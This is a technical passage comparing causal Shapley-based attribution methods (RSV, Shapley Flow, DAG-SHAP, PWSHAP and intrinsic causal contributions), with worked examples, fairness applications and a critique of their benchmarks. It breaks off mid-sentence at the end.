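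Singal and Michailidis conclude that anyone who accepts the axioms should use only RSV. But three of the four axioms refer to vⱼ, which the recursion defines, so accepting them means judging an edge by the credit its starting node would lose without it, with each edge fully on or fully off. Shapley Flow's axioms also depend on a prior choice of which histories to allow. Singal and Michailidis acknowledge that other sets of desirable properties may exist, and that the context may help to choose between them.

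Singal and colleagues list four other properties of RSV that researchers often want from attribution methods. Implementation invariance means that sources get the same credit under any two models that compute the same output from them. Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the scores. Sensitivity requires a source's score to reflect whether the output depends on it at all, and monotonicity requires the score to reflect whether the output always rises with it.

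### Scores without the recursion

If all the structural equations are linear and the noise averages zero, RSV has a simple formula. The score of the edge from j to k is

(change in j) × (coefficient of j in the equation for k) × (total effect of one unit of k on the output)

where the last factor is 1 if k is the output. In the model Y = 5·X1 + X2 + X3, the edge from X1 to X2 gets 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Path coefficients, path-specific effects and RSV all agree for linear models, and so does Shapley Flow. The methods only need different principles for dividing the credit when causes interact.

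For nonlinear models, Singal and Michailidis derive a formula based on paths. To score the edge from i to j, take each path W from node 0 to i and extend it by this edge. Let m be the number of edges on the extended path. Its "sister edges" are the other edges that leave the nodes on W. Then

π(i → j) = Σ_W Σ_A κ(A) · Σ_V (−1)^(m − |V|) · y(A ∪ V ∪ R)

where A runs over the sets of sister edges, V over the sets of edges on the extended path, and R contains all edges that leave nodes outside W. The weight κ(A) is a product of Shapley weights, one for each node on W.

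The inner sum measures what the edges of the path achieve only in combination. For two edges, it is the output with both active, minus the outputs with just one active, plus the output with neither. For X1 → f in the two-feature example, the path consists of the edge from node 0 to X1 and then X1 → f itself. The sister edges are the one from node 0 to N2 and X1 → X2. Each of their four combinations has a weight of 1/4:

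| Active sister edges | Inner sum |
|---|---|
| none | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| X1 → X2 | 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 → N2 | 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 |
| both | 6 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 |

The average is 1.5. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are also the credits this edge received in the four runs of Shapley Flow.

Because the weights κ(A) add up to 1, the scores can be estimated from random sets of sister edges, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Singal and Michailidis tested this estimate on layered graphs in which every node is the product of all the nodes in the layer before. With two layers of three nodes and sources that go from 0 to 1, each edge into a source or into the output has an exact score of 1/3 by symmetry, and each edge between the layers has 1/9. Path-specific effects are all zero in these graphs because no path can raise the output alone.

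The formula and the uniqueness theorem don't require y to be an average. It could also be a quantile of the output, for example to explain a change in the lowest tenth of incomes.

### Who broke the bottle?

Singal and Michailidis first apply RSV to overdetermination, where several causes would each have been enough to produce the effect. In a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle.

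In the simplest model, the bottle breaks if either Suzy or Billy throws. This is the OR model, so RSV gives each of them 1/2, while path-specific effects give each 1. A more detailed model has one node for whether Suzy's rock hits and another for whether Billy's does, and Billy's can hit only if Suzy's doesn't. RSV still gives each thrower 1/2.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility (2004) changes between the two models. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a person's action decisive. In the simple model, each thrower has a degree of 1/2, since either becomes decisive if the other holds back. In the detailed model, Suzy keeps 1/2 but Billy drops to 0 if we consider only situations that respect the order of the hits. If many other people throw, Suzy's degree shrinks towards 0 and everyone else's is 0. Singal and Michailidis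 object that, under this measure, nobody is responsible for a harm that enough people cause together. RSV would divide the credit equally among all the throwers.

The stability of the RSV scores has a cost. Many people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, and the detailed model contains the information that supports this. RSV can't use it to change the throwers' scores, because both models compute the same outcome from the same throws. We can see some of it in the edges, though. Applying the definition to the detailed model gives these scores:

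| Edge | RSV |
|---|---|
| Suzy throws → Suzy's rock hits | 0.5 |
| Billy throws → Billy's rock hits | 0.5 |
| Suzy's rock hits → bottle breaks | 0.75 |
| Suzy's rock hits → Billy's rock hits | −0.25 |
| Billy's rock hits → bottle breaks | 0.25 |

The negative score reflects that Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Billy's hit still passes on 0.25 units, although his rock never hits anything. These units come from cases where Suzy's throw has not yet taken effect or her hit has not yet affected Billy's.

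A user who thinks the order of the throws matters can describe the change in two steps, first Suzy's throw and then Billy's. Suzy then gets all the credit under both models, because the bottle is already broken when Billy throws.

RSV also depends on the background. Suppose two voters choose candidate 1 and a third chooses candidate 2, so candidate 1 wins. If all three were undecided in the background, RSV gives 2/3 to each supporter and −1/3 to the opponent. If the opponent had already decided in the background, each supporter gets 1/2 and the opponent gets zero. The degree of responsibility is 1 for each supporter, because the win depended on both votes.

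### How much of an income gap is unfair?

The second application concerns discrimination. Singal and Michailidis take a causal graph from earlier studies of census data but invent the equations, so the numbers illustrate the method and aren't evidence about actual discrimination. Race, sex and age affect education, marital status, working hours and the probability of having a high income. Race and sex each take the value 0 or 1, and each has a direct edge to income that Singal and Michailidis regard as unfair.

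For 40-year-olds, changing both race and sex from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a high income from 0.46 to 0.89, an increase of 0.43. The table shows how this is divided among the edges that leave race and sex, omitting one whose score rounds to zero:

| Edge | RSV | Path-specific effects |
|---|---|---|
| race → income | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| race → education | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| sex → income | 0.19 | 0.24 |
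| sex → working hours | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.54 |

RSV attributes about 90% of the gap to the two unfair edges. The path-specific effects add up to more than the whole gap, which would be awkward for a court deciding how much of a difference an employer is responsible for, one of the uses Singal and Michailidis have in mind.

Without the direct effects in the income equation, the gap falls to 0.05, and RSV sends 0.04 of it through education and 0.01 through working hours. With weak direct effects, the gap is 0.15, and each unfair edge carries 0.05. Age gets zero in all these cases because it doesn't change. If age also rises from 40 to 45 in the case with weak direct effects, the gap grows to 0.27 and age gets 0.13.

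RSV doesn't show which edges are unfair. The edge from race to education would have the same score whether it reflected unequal access to schools or voluntary choices. A more detailed graph can help. Singal and Michailidis add a node for where people live, which depends on race and affects both education and income. They count the edge from location to education as unfair, because one location has worse access to education, but not the edge from location to income, which might only reflect the cost of living. A single score for location would combine these two edges. When 30% of people with race 1 and 3% of people with race 0 live in the better location, the unfair edge accounts for 0.01 of a total gap of 0.16. When the shares are 60% and 6%, it accounts for 0.02 of 0.19.

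### Where RSV and Shapley Flow disagree

Singal and Michailidis don't mention Shapley Flow in their 2024 paper. In their talk, Singal and colleagues call RSV's "top-down" approach fundamentally different from "bottom-up" ones, but they don't name any bottom-up method. This distinction wouldn't separate RSV from Shapley Flow, since both methods start at the sources and give them the same credit.

The two methods can disagree only if some node can be reached by several paths and has several outgoing edges. If there is no such node, every node with several outgoing edges changes only once in each run of Shapley Flow. At any point in the run, each of these edges has therefore delivered either its background value or its final value for that run, like an inactive or active edge in RSV. In the two-feature example, X1 has two outgoing edges but changes only once, and X2 changes twice but has only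 one outgoing edge.

A small graph meets the condition. Its sources A and B each go from 0 to 1, and M = A + B. Nodes C and D each copy M. The output Y is 1 if C is at least 1 and D is at least 2, and 0 otherwise, so Y goes from 0 to 1.

Both methods give 1/2 to each source, because the output changes only when both sources have changed. All of this credit reaches M, and each method has to divide it between M's edges to C and D.

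In Shapley Flow, M changes twice. Whichever source comes first raises M to 1, and depth-first search passes this value to both C and D before it turns to the other source. The output is still 0. The second source raises M to 2, and there are two ways to continue:

| Order after the second source | C and D after the first update | Output | C and D after the second update | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
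| M → C, then M → D | 2 and 1 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| M → D, then M → C | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

In both cases, the output rises when D receives the value 2. By then C is already at least 1, so it makes no difference whether C has received its second update. M → D therefore gets 1 in every run, and M → C gets 0.

In RSV, each edge is active or inactive throughout:

| Active edges out of M | C and D | Output |
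|---|---|---|
| none | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| M → C | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| M → D | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| both | 2 and 2 | 1 |

All the credit passes through M, so v_M equals the change in output. Each edge adds nothing when it comes first and the whole change when it comes second, so each gets 1/2.

Each result violates an axiom of the other method. Shapley Flow violates flow symmetry because the two edges add the same amount to v_M but get different scores. RSV violates Shapley Flow's dummy axiom because M → C never changes the output in an allowed history, yet RSV gives it 1/2. Both theorems are still correct. An edge that makes no difference in one game can matter in the other, because the allowed histories never keep C at 0 while D reaches 2.

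RSV gives the better answer here for someone who wants to know which links the prediction relies on. Removing M → C would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so a score of zero for this edge is misleading. Shapley Flow's answer makes more sense if each source's change really does spread through the graph before the next begins, because the last change then needs only the edge to D. But if we replace A and B with one source that takes M from 0 to 2 in a single step, Shapley Flow gives 1/2 to each edge, as RSV does. Its scores below M therefore depend on whether we describe the cause of M as one variable or two.

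The two methods also disagree about nullity if the model is changed slightly. Suppose that Y is 1 only if C is exactly 1 and D is exactly 2. The output is 0 in both the background and the foreground, and it stays at 0 whichever edges are active, so RSV gives every edge zero. But in half of the runs of Shapley Flow, D receives its second update before C does, so the output rises to 1 and then returns to 0 when C receives its own. On average, M → D gets 1/2 and M → C gets −1/2, although C and D are copies of the same number. If the links had real delays, this brief rise could happen and might need explaining, but RSV's zeros seem a more sensible account of the difference between background and foreground.

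## Does credit have to flow through the graph?

Shapley Flow and RSV both conserve credit, so any credit that enters a node also leaves it. DAG-SHAP, the method of Sun and colleagues, does not require this. Each edge gets only the change in output that its own step adds. The edge scores sum to the total change, but they no longer show how much influence travels along each edge.

### Interventions on single edges

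An ordinary intervention on X1 changes the value that all its effects receive, whereas an edge intervention changes it for only one of them. If S is the set of edges with interventions, each edge in S delivers the foreground value of its starting node, and every other edge delivers its starting node's current value.

Changes can therefore pass through an edge before its own turn, which can't happen in Shapley Flow or RSV. In the two-feature example (X2 = X1 + N2 and f = X1·X2 + X2), intervening on X1 → X2 alone raises X2 to 1. The edge X2 → f passes this value on at once, while X1 → f still delivers 0 because X1 itself hasn't changed. The output therefore rises to 0·1 + 1 = 1.

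DAG-SHAP intervenes on the edges one after another and averages over the possible orders. It uses only topological orders, in which all the edges into a node come before any edge out of it. The score of an edge e is

Ψ(e) = (1/|Π|) · Σ_π { E[ f | do(edges up to and including e) ] − E[ f | do(edges before e) ] }

where π runs over the set Π of topological orders. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

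DAG-SHAP's graph contains only features and the output, so the two-feature example has three edges and N2 is not a node. X1 → X2 must come before X2 → f, which leaves three orders. The table gives the change in output credited to each edge:

| Order | X1 → f | X1 → X2 | X2 → f |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → f, X2 → f | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → f, X1 → f | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| X1 → f, X1 → X2, X2 → f | 0 | 2 | 4 |
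| Average | 4/3 | 4/3 | 10/3 |

In the second order, X1 → X2 raises X2 and the output to 1. X2 → f then passes on the foreground value of 3, raising the output to 3, and the direct edge adds the last 3 units. Adding up the credit on each feature's outgoing edges gives 8/3 to X1 and 10/3 to X2.

### What the scores mean without flow

| Edge | Shapley Flow | DAG-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 1.5 | 1.33 |
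| X1 → X2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| N2 → X2 | 3 | not in the graph |
| X2 → f | 4.5 | 3.33 |
| Sum of all edges | 10.5 | 6 |

The methods differ mainly in the credit they give X2 → f. Shapley Flow credits this edge with everything that passes through it, including 1.5 units from X1. In DAG-SHAP, X1 → X2 has already received the credit for raising X2 from 0 to 1, so X2 → f gets credit only for the rise from 1 to 3, which comes from N2. Each order starts at the background prediction and ends at the foreground prediction, and each edge accounts for one step between them, so the steps always add up to 6.

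A user who wants one share per feature can read it directly from these scores, without choosing a cut. But the scores on a cut no longer have to add up to the change in the model's output. The two edges into f score 1.33 and 3.33, which sum to 4.67, so they don't explain how the model gets a change of 6 from its two inputs.

DAG-SHAP also gives no credit to a feature that its parents fully determine. By the time one of the feature's outgoing edges has its turn, all the incoming edges already deliver foreground values. The feature has already reached its foreground value and passed it on, so intervening on that edge changes nothing. In the additive sprinkler graph, season → sprinkler gets 2 units, season → rain gets 1, and all other edges get zero. The feature scores are the same as in ASV, including the zeros that Wang and colleagues criticised. The scores also don't show that one of the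 sprinkler's 2 units reaches the output directly and the other through the wetness.

### Why some orders are missing

In the two-feature example, ASV gives X1 a score of 2, DAG-SHAP gives it 2.67, and Shapley Flow gives it 3. The scores differ because the methods allow different orders.

ASV always adds X1 before X2, so X1 never gets credit for a gain that also requires N2. DAG-SHAP can add the direct edge from X1 after X2 → f, and the direct edge then gets credit for such a gain. Sun and colleagues illustrate the advantage with X2 = X1·N2 and Y = X1·X2, where N2 is uniform between 0 and 1. X1 has a background value of 0, and both features have a foreground value of 1. ASV divides the change of 1 equally, while DAG-SHAP gives 2/3 to X1 and 1/3 to X2. Sun and colleagues consider it evident that X1 matters more, since it affects the output both directly and through X2. Treating X1 and N2 as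 independent sources supports their view, since the Shapley formula then gives X1 3/4.

That calculation also includes the order in which N2 changes first, as Shapley Flow does if N2 is in the graph. DAG-SHAP can't use this order, because the edge X2 → f always carries the observed value of X2. In the two-feature example that value is 3, one unit of which came from X1. If X2 → f came first, X2 would also get credit for that unit.

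A practical benefit of the restriction is that DAG-SHAP needs only the distribution of each feature given its parents, because it fixes a feature's value only after processing all the edges into that feature. Changing N2 before X1 would require the structural equation, because we would have to know what X2 would have been with the new noise and the old X1.

But the restriction can also produce a poor answer. Suppose that X2 = X1·N2 and the model outputs X2, with X1 and N2 both going from 0 to 1. X1 might be whether a doctor prescribes a drug, N2 whether the patient takes it, and X2 whether the drug is in the patient's blood. The graph is a chain, so it has only one topological order. X1 → X2 comes first and changes nothing, because N2 is still 0. X2 → f then raises the output to 1. DAG-SHAP therefore gives X2 all the credit and X1 none, although the output would still be 0 if the doctor hadn't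 prescribed the drug. Shapley Flow with a noise node gives X1 and N2 1/2 each.

### Four properties and a comparison

Sun and colleagues justify DAG-SHAP with four properties, which they state in words:

- Causality: a feature's score depends on how interventions change the output, not on observed correlations.
- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to the model's output minus the baseline.
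- Externality: the method evaluates a feature in coalitions that include all its descendants, so that it can share in joint gains.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, not for what it inherits from other features.

The comparison of methods also includes a causal version of ASV, which gives the same scores as ASV when the graph is known.

| Method | Causality | Efficiency | Externality | Exogeneity |
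|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | no | yes | yes | yes |
| On-manifold SHAP | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ASV | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Causal Shapley value | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley Flow | yes | no | yes | no |
| RSV | yes | no | no | no |
| DAG-SHAP | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Efficiency is a precise condition, but the other three leave room for interpretation. Causality, for example, requires "appropriate" interventions. The causal Shapley value intervenes on every feature it scores, but it fails this condition under Sun and colleagues' reading. It can force X2 to its observed value while X1 keeps its background distribution, although X2 may have reached that value only because of X1. Sun and colleagues don't count this intervention as appropriate, but someone who could actually set X2 might.

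Some of the entries for exogeneity are also hard to reconcile with the definition. Independent SHAP is marked as passing, but in the two-feature example it gives 4.5 units to X2, including credit for the part of X2 that came from X1. The causal Shapley value is also marked as passing, although Sun and colleagues criticise it elsewhere for mixing X2's own contribution with what X2 inherits from X1.

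DAG-SHAP satisfies externality only in part. The proof covers features with a route to the output that is independent of the other feature. X1 has such a route in the two-feature example but not in the prescription example, where X1 gets no share of the joint gain. If externality requires coalitions with all of a feature's descendants, as the definition says, DAG-SHAP violates it on every chain.

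Sun and colleagues also call DAG-SHAP the only method that has all four properties. By their own assessment, this is true among the methods they compare. They argue in their proofs that DAG-SHAP has the properties, but not that every other rule must lack one of them. The uniqueness theorems for Shapley Flow and RSV, by contrast, rule out every alternative, given their axioms.

The same arguments also work for a rule that doesn't give all topological orders equal weight. This rule builds each order step by step, choosing at random among the edges that may come next. In the two-feature example, the order that starts with X1 → f has a probability of 1/2, and the other two have 1/4 each. The scores become 1 for X1 → f, 1.5 for X1 → X2 and 3.5 for X2 → f, and X1 gets 2.5 instead of 2.67. The scores still sum to 6, and the arguments for the other three properties don't depend on equal weights.

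### Are the objections to flow-based methods justified?

The efficiency objection holds only if we add up the scores of all features. Wang and colleagues require scores to sum to the total only on each cut. Singal and Michailidis require this only of the source nodes, and define an intermediate node's score as the credit that flows into it. Both methods therefore satisfy their own versions of efficiency, but unlike DAG-SHAP, neither divides the total among all features at once.

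According to the exogeneity objection, flow-based methods treat intermediate features as if they only passed on the influence of other features, so X2 gets no credit for the influence it adds itself. Every feature in Sun and colleagues' data adds some influence of its own, so they left both methods out of their experiments.

The objection applies to Shapley Flow only if the graph lacks noise nodes, and Wang and colleagues include them. In the two-feature example, the edge from N2 shows X2's own contribution of 3 units. If we credit X2 with these 3 units and X1 with the 3 units that start there, the feature scores also sum to 6. These scores arguably have all four properties above, which is another reason to doubt that only DAG-SHAP's scores do.

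The objection applies more strongly to RSV as published. The 2021 version has no noise variables and the 2024 version keeps the noise fixed, so a user who wants to measure X2's own contribution has to treat N2 as a source. The method allows this, because its sources can be any independent variables with background and foreground values.

In the comparison, RSV also fails on externality, on the grounds that it scores parents before their children. But it scores the parents with all the edges below them active, so they can share in gains that arise further down. In the two-feature example, RSV gives X1 3 units, more than DAG-SHAP does. Shapley Flow passes on externality even though it gives every edge in this example the same score as RSV.

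### Giving credit to the noise itself

To measure what each feature adds, we can also credit the noise terms instead of the edges between features. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* does this for uncertainty about an outcome, rather than for a single prediction.

One of its examples is a chain of train delays. Suppose train A is ten minutes late, train B waits for it and loses another two minutes, and train C waits for B. If B had been on time, C would have avoided the whole twelve-minute delay. But ten of those minutes came from A, and B's intrinsic contribution depends only on the delay B added.

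Ordinary interventions measure influence, which can differ from contribution. In a second example, three authors write a document in turn. Each contributes one section, but the last author has the most influence over the final text because they could also have corrected the first two sections. If the first section contains a mistake, we might blame the last author for leaving it in, even though that author didn't write it.

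To compute the intrinsic contributions, we substitute the structural equations into each other until the outcome depends only on the noise terms, one for each feature. A source counts as its own noise. The noise terms are then the players in an ordinary Shapley game with the value function

v(S) = −ψ( Y | noise terms in S )

where Y is the outcome and ψ measures how much uncertainty remains, on average, once we know the noise terms in S. It can be the variance or, for discrete outcomes, the entropy. The scores add up to the total uncertainty.

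Suppose each source in the two-feature example independently takes its background or foreground value with equal probability. The output is then 0, 2, 2 or 6, and its variance is 4.75. Knowing either X1 or N2 reduces the variance to 2.5 on average, and knowing both reduces it to zero. Each source therefore removes 2.25 if it is learned first and 2.5 if it is learned second. Averaging over the two orders gives X1 and X2 an intrinsic contribution of 2.375 each.

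Noise is awkward to intervene on because it usually can't be observed or controlled. The paper instead proposes a structure-preserving intervention on the feature itself. We observe the values of the feature's parents, draw new noise from its usual distribution, and set the feature to the value its equation gives. Unlike an ordinary intervention, this preserves both the feature's dependence on its parents and the joint distribution of the data.

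However, we still need the equations, and data may not determine them. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, and the graph has an edge from X to Y. Y might equal its own noise, in which case X contributes nothing. But Y might also be the exclusive OR of X and the noise, which would produce exactly the same data. X then contributes half of the one bit of uncertainty in Y. The paper compares this second case to encryption, where a text contributes to its encrypted version even if the two look unrelated to anyone without the key.

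Sun and colleagues object that intrinsic contributions therefore need stronger assumptions than DAG-SHAP, which can't distinguish the two cases and doesn't have to. If a model outputs Y and both tosses come up 1, DAG-SHAP gives X zero credit in either case, because knowing X alone doesn't change the expected value of Y. This loses information for someone who knows the equations, but someone who has only the graph and data doesn't have to guess which case applies.

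The influence credited to a feature itself also depends on which causes the graph includes. If we leave out X1, all the variation in X2 looks like noise, and X2 gets credit for everything it inherited from X1. This applies to both DAG-SHAP and the noise nodes in Shapley Flow.

### Following one variable along its paths

Sometimes only one variable is of interest, such as a medical treatment, or an applicant's sex in a model of university admissions. *PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues, 2023) scores the paths from one such variable, T, to the output. T must be binary and a direct or indirect cause of the outcome.

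For any set S of the other features, they first compute the effect of T when the features in S are known:

Ψ_S = v(S and T = 1) − v(S and T = 0)

where v is the on-manifold value function. The score of the path through a feature C is then the effect of T when all the other features are known, minus its effect when all of them except C are known. In the admissions example, the score of the path through the choice of department is the effect of sex given department and exam results, minus its effect given exam results alone.

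These scores can have the opposite sign to the one a reader of Shapley Flow would expect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives applicants to an easy department a 60% chance of admission and applicants to a competitive one a 20% chance, whatever their sex or exam results. If 75% of women and 25% of men choose the competitive department, women have an average chance of 30% and men 50%. With T = 1 for women, the effect of sex is −20 percentage points when the department is unknown and zero when it is known. The path score is therefore 0 − (−20) = +20 points, even though the route through department lowers women's chances, because the score measures how the apparent effect of sex changes once we know the department.

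The calculation doesn't use the directions of the edges. If someone mistakes a feature that T affects for one that affects T, the score stays the same and only its interpretation changes. In the causal Shapley value, the same mistake would reduce T's indirect effect to zero. Ter-Minassian and colleagues see ignoring the directions as an advantage, because experts who disagree about the causes can still use the same scores. But the scores alone can't separate inherited from added influence, because that distinction depends entirely on the directions.

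They also use on-manifold values to guard against manipulation. A developer could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on impossible inputs. Independent SHAP uses such inputs, so it might make the model look fair. On-manifold values are harder to fool in this way. Unlike DAG-SHAP scores, though, the path scores don't add up to the change in the prediction, so a court or regulator couldn't use them to divide an admissions gap into shares.

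## How do edge scores and feature scores compare on data?

Nobody can observe the true attribution of a prediction, so researchers testing scores on data must first choose what the scores should match. Wang and colleagues chose the effects of each feature in linear models, and discussed individual cases for nonlinear models. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark by applying ASV to a modified graph. In both papers, the proposed method came closest to the chosen target, but that target is almost the same as what the method computes by definition.

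### Linear models

Wang and colleagues used a health survey, census data and synthetic data from a random graph with ten nodes. The model and the equations relating the features were all linear. For each feature, they computed two effects as correct answers. The direct effect is the feature's change multiplied by its coefficient in the model. The indirect effect, as they define it, is the change in output when an intervention moves the feature from its background value to its foreground value. This includes the direct effect, so "total effect" is a better name.

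The table shows the mean absolute errors over 1,000 test cases and all the nodes in the graph:

| Method | Direct: health | Direct: census | Direct: synthetic | Total: health | Total: census | Total: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ASV | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
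| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A linear version of the two-feature example shows where these errors come from. Keep X2 = X1 + N2, but let the model be f = X1 + X2, so that the output goes from 0 to 4:

| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 3 |
| Total effect | 2 | 3 |
| Independent SHAP | 1 | 3 |
| ASV | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley Flow, edge to the output | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley Flow, all outgoing edges | 2 | 3 |

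X1's direct and total effects differ, so no single score can equal both. Independent SHAP matches the direct effects. ASV matches the total effect of X1, but it gives X2 credit only for what N2 adds. Its result for X1 agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that ASV has no error for the total effects of source nodes. Shapley Flow gives a separate number for each effect.

Shapley Flow's zero errors therefore follow from the definitions, as they would for any linear model and any graph. The test confirms that the code works and shows how much a user can miss by reading one kind of score as the other. It can't show that Shapley Flow divides credit well when causes interact, because causes don't interact in a linear model. A user who wanted only these two effects could also get them by computing independent SHAP scores and then intervening on each feature in turn, but Shapley Flow adds the routes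 between the features.

The chain of four identical copies, where the model uses only the last one, is an extreme example of the same point. Independent SHAP gives all the credit to the last copy, ASV gives it all to the first, and on-manifold SHAP spreads it across all four. Shapley Flow's edge scores show both where the change started and which copy passed it to the model.

### Why age looked protective

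The health data come from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey and include 18 demographic and laboratory measurements for each of 9,932 people. Wang and colleagues trained 100 boosted decision trees to predict survival. The output is a log hazard ratio, so a positive score means the feature raised the predicted risk of death. They compared each person with one randomly chosen background person and sampled 10,000 orders for each method.

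In their main example, the background person is 35 and the foreground person is 40. The table shows some of the scores:

| Feature | Background | Foreground | Independent SHAP | On-manifold SHAP | ASV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 40 | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Serum magnesium | 1.37 | 1.19 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Serum protein | 7.6 | 6.5 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Blood protein (group) | | | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

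ASV gives age more credit than independent SHAP does because age also affects the prediction through blood pressure. Shapley Flow shows this route as a separate edge.

On-manifold SHAP makes being five years older look protective, although older people in the data die earlier. This happens because the method can reveal magnesium before age. People with a magnesium level of 1.19 are older than 40 on average, so revealing this level raises the expected age and with it the predicted risk, and the increase is added to magnesium's score. Revealing that the person is only 40 then lowers the predicted risk, which gives age a negative score. Independent SHAP and ASV never use someone's magnesium level to estimate their age, so their scores for age stay positive.

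The negative score is reasonable as a measure of how learning this person's age changes an estimate of their risk. They are younger than their other measurements suggest, so learning their age lowers the estimate. The score would mislead a reader who took it to mean that ageing from 35 to 40 lowers the risk.

The sign can also change in the other direction. In another example, Wang and colleagues averaged over 100 background people with a mean age of 50. The foreground person was 51, so age should have mattered little. Independent SHAP and ASV gave it −0.07 and −0.08, but on-manifold SHAP gave it 0.23. This person's systolic blood pressure was 118, which is typical of someone younger, so adding the true age raised the predicted risk. The example also shows that the sign changes don't depend on using a single background person.

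In a third case, the background person is Black and 35, and the foreground person is white and 42. Race scores −0.06 in independent SHAP and −0.24 in ASV, and Shapley Flow traces the difference to edges from race to blood pressure, magnesium and blood protein. In the data, changing race from Black to white goes with an average increase of 0.07 milliequivalents per litre in magnesium, so under the graph, race accounts for part of this person's higher magnesium.

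That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the graph, which Wang and colleagues drew by hand from what they describe as their limited understanding of the causes. They call it an oversimplification and warn that the relationship between race and laboratory measurements is far more complex. If income, diet or access to care accounts for the difference in magnesium, a direct edge from race leaves out the causes that a doctor or policymaker could change.

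The graph also affects the comparison with ASV. Serum protein scores −0.09 in independent SHAP and zero in ASV, where the credit went to "blood protein", a grouping node that Wang and colleagues added to the graph. They present the difference as evidence that ASV ignores direct effects. However, the "ASV" scores here are Shapley Flow's scores for noise nodes. ASV itself has no grouping nodes, so it might have given serum protein a nonzero score.

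These cases show how the methods come to disagree, which helps with interpreting the scores, but they don't show how common the disagreements are. Wang and colleagues discuss three people from the survey and don't count how often age, or any other feature, changes sign among the rest.

### Opposite effects in the census data

The census data cover 32,561 people and 12 features, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues used a graph similar to the one in the original work on ASV, with sex, race and native country among the sources.

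In one case, the background person is 39 and the foreground person is a 30-year-old born in India. Age scores zero in independent SHAP but 0.13 in ASV, so nearly all of its effect is indirect. In another case, age seems unimportant under all three feature-based methods, but Shapley Flow shows that its effects through different edges are opposite and largely cancel out.

Across 1,000 randomly selected people, age had an average score of 0.01 under every feature-based method, and sex had an average score of −0.01 or zero. In Shapley Flow, each feature's direct and indirect effects had opposite signs. A feature score can hide this pattern, which an investigator looking for discrimination would want to know about.

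The average scores describe effects on the predicted probability of each person's actual income class. A positive score therefore means that the feature made a high income seem more likely for someone who earns more than $50,000, but less likely for someone who earns less. A positive average shows that the feature helped the model predict correctly. Opposite signs on two routes don't show that being older raises predicted income by one route and lowers it by the other. To find that out, one would have to average the scores for the probability of a high income.

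### The benchmark for DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on one synthetic and two real data sets. In the synthetic data, X1 and X2 are sources, and

X3 = X1 + X2 + N3, X4 = X1 + X2 + N4, Y = X1·X3 + X2·X4

where both sources and both noise terms are uniform between 0 and 10. The first real data set is a version of the census data with six features. The second, which the economist Zvi Griliches used in 1976 to study the wages of young men, has three: IQ, education and years in the current job. For each data set, they trained a neural network and a set of boosted trees.

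To get a benchmark, they split each feature that has several outgoing edges into copies with one outgoing edge each. In the synthetic data, X1 becomes three copies, which lead to X3, X4 and Y. They then computed ASV on the new graph and added up the scores of each feature's copies. The table gives the mean absolute differences from this benchmark:

| Method | Synthetic: network | Synthetic: trees | Census: network | Census: trees | Wages: network | Wages: trees |
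|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 4.21 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Independent SHAP | 19.80 | 21.30 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| On-manifold SHAP | 31.02 | 32.15 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Causal Shapley value | 58.75 | 33.98 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ASV | 78.92 | 94.09 | 0.63 | 2.11 | 1.76 | 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP has the smallest error in every column. The margin is widest for the wage data and narrowest for the census data with boosted trees, where the causal Shapley value comes close.

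But the benchmark is DAG-SHAP in another form. In the original two-feature example, X1 has two outgoing edges, so we split it into copy A, which leads to the output, and copy B, which leads to X2. ASV then requires only that B come before X2, which leaves three orders. DAG-SHAP uses the same three orders for the edges and gives the same credit: 4/3 to A, 4/3 to B and 10/3 to X2. After the split, each node has a single outgoing edge, so changing the node is the same as intervening on its edge.

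With exact calculations, DAG-SHAP's error would therefore be zero or close to it, so its measured error is mostly estimation error. Sun and colleagues sampled 200 orders for each prediction, then repeated the calculation to measure how much the scores varied by chance. After they subtracted this variation, DAG-SHAP's error on the synthetic data fell from 6.84 to 3.12 for the neural network and from 4.21 to 0.30 for the trees. Its errors remained the smallest in all six columns.

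Sun and colleagues argue that the benchmark is the right target because the copies of X1 together represent its whole influence, so their scores should add up to the score of X1. Someone who accepts this, along with ASV's rule that X2 must come after its causes, should accept DAG-SHAP too. Someone who thinks that X1 and N2 should be able to change in either order would choose a different benchmark. In the two-feature example, the choice changes the ranking:

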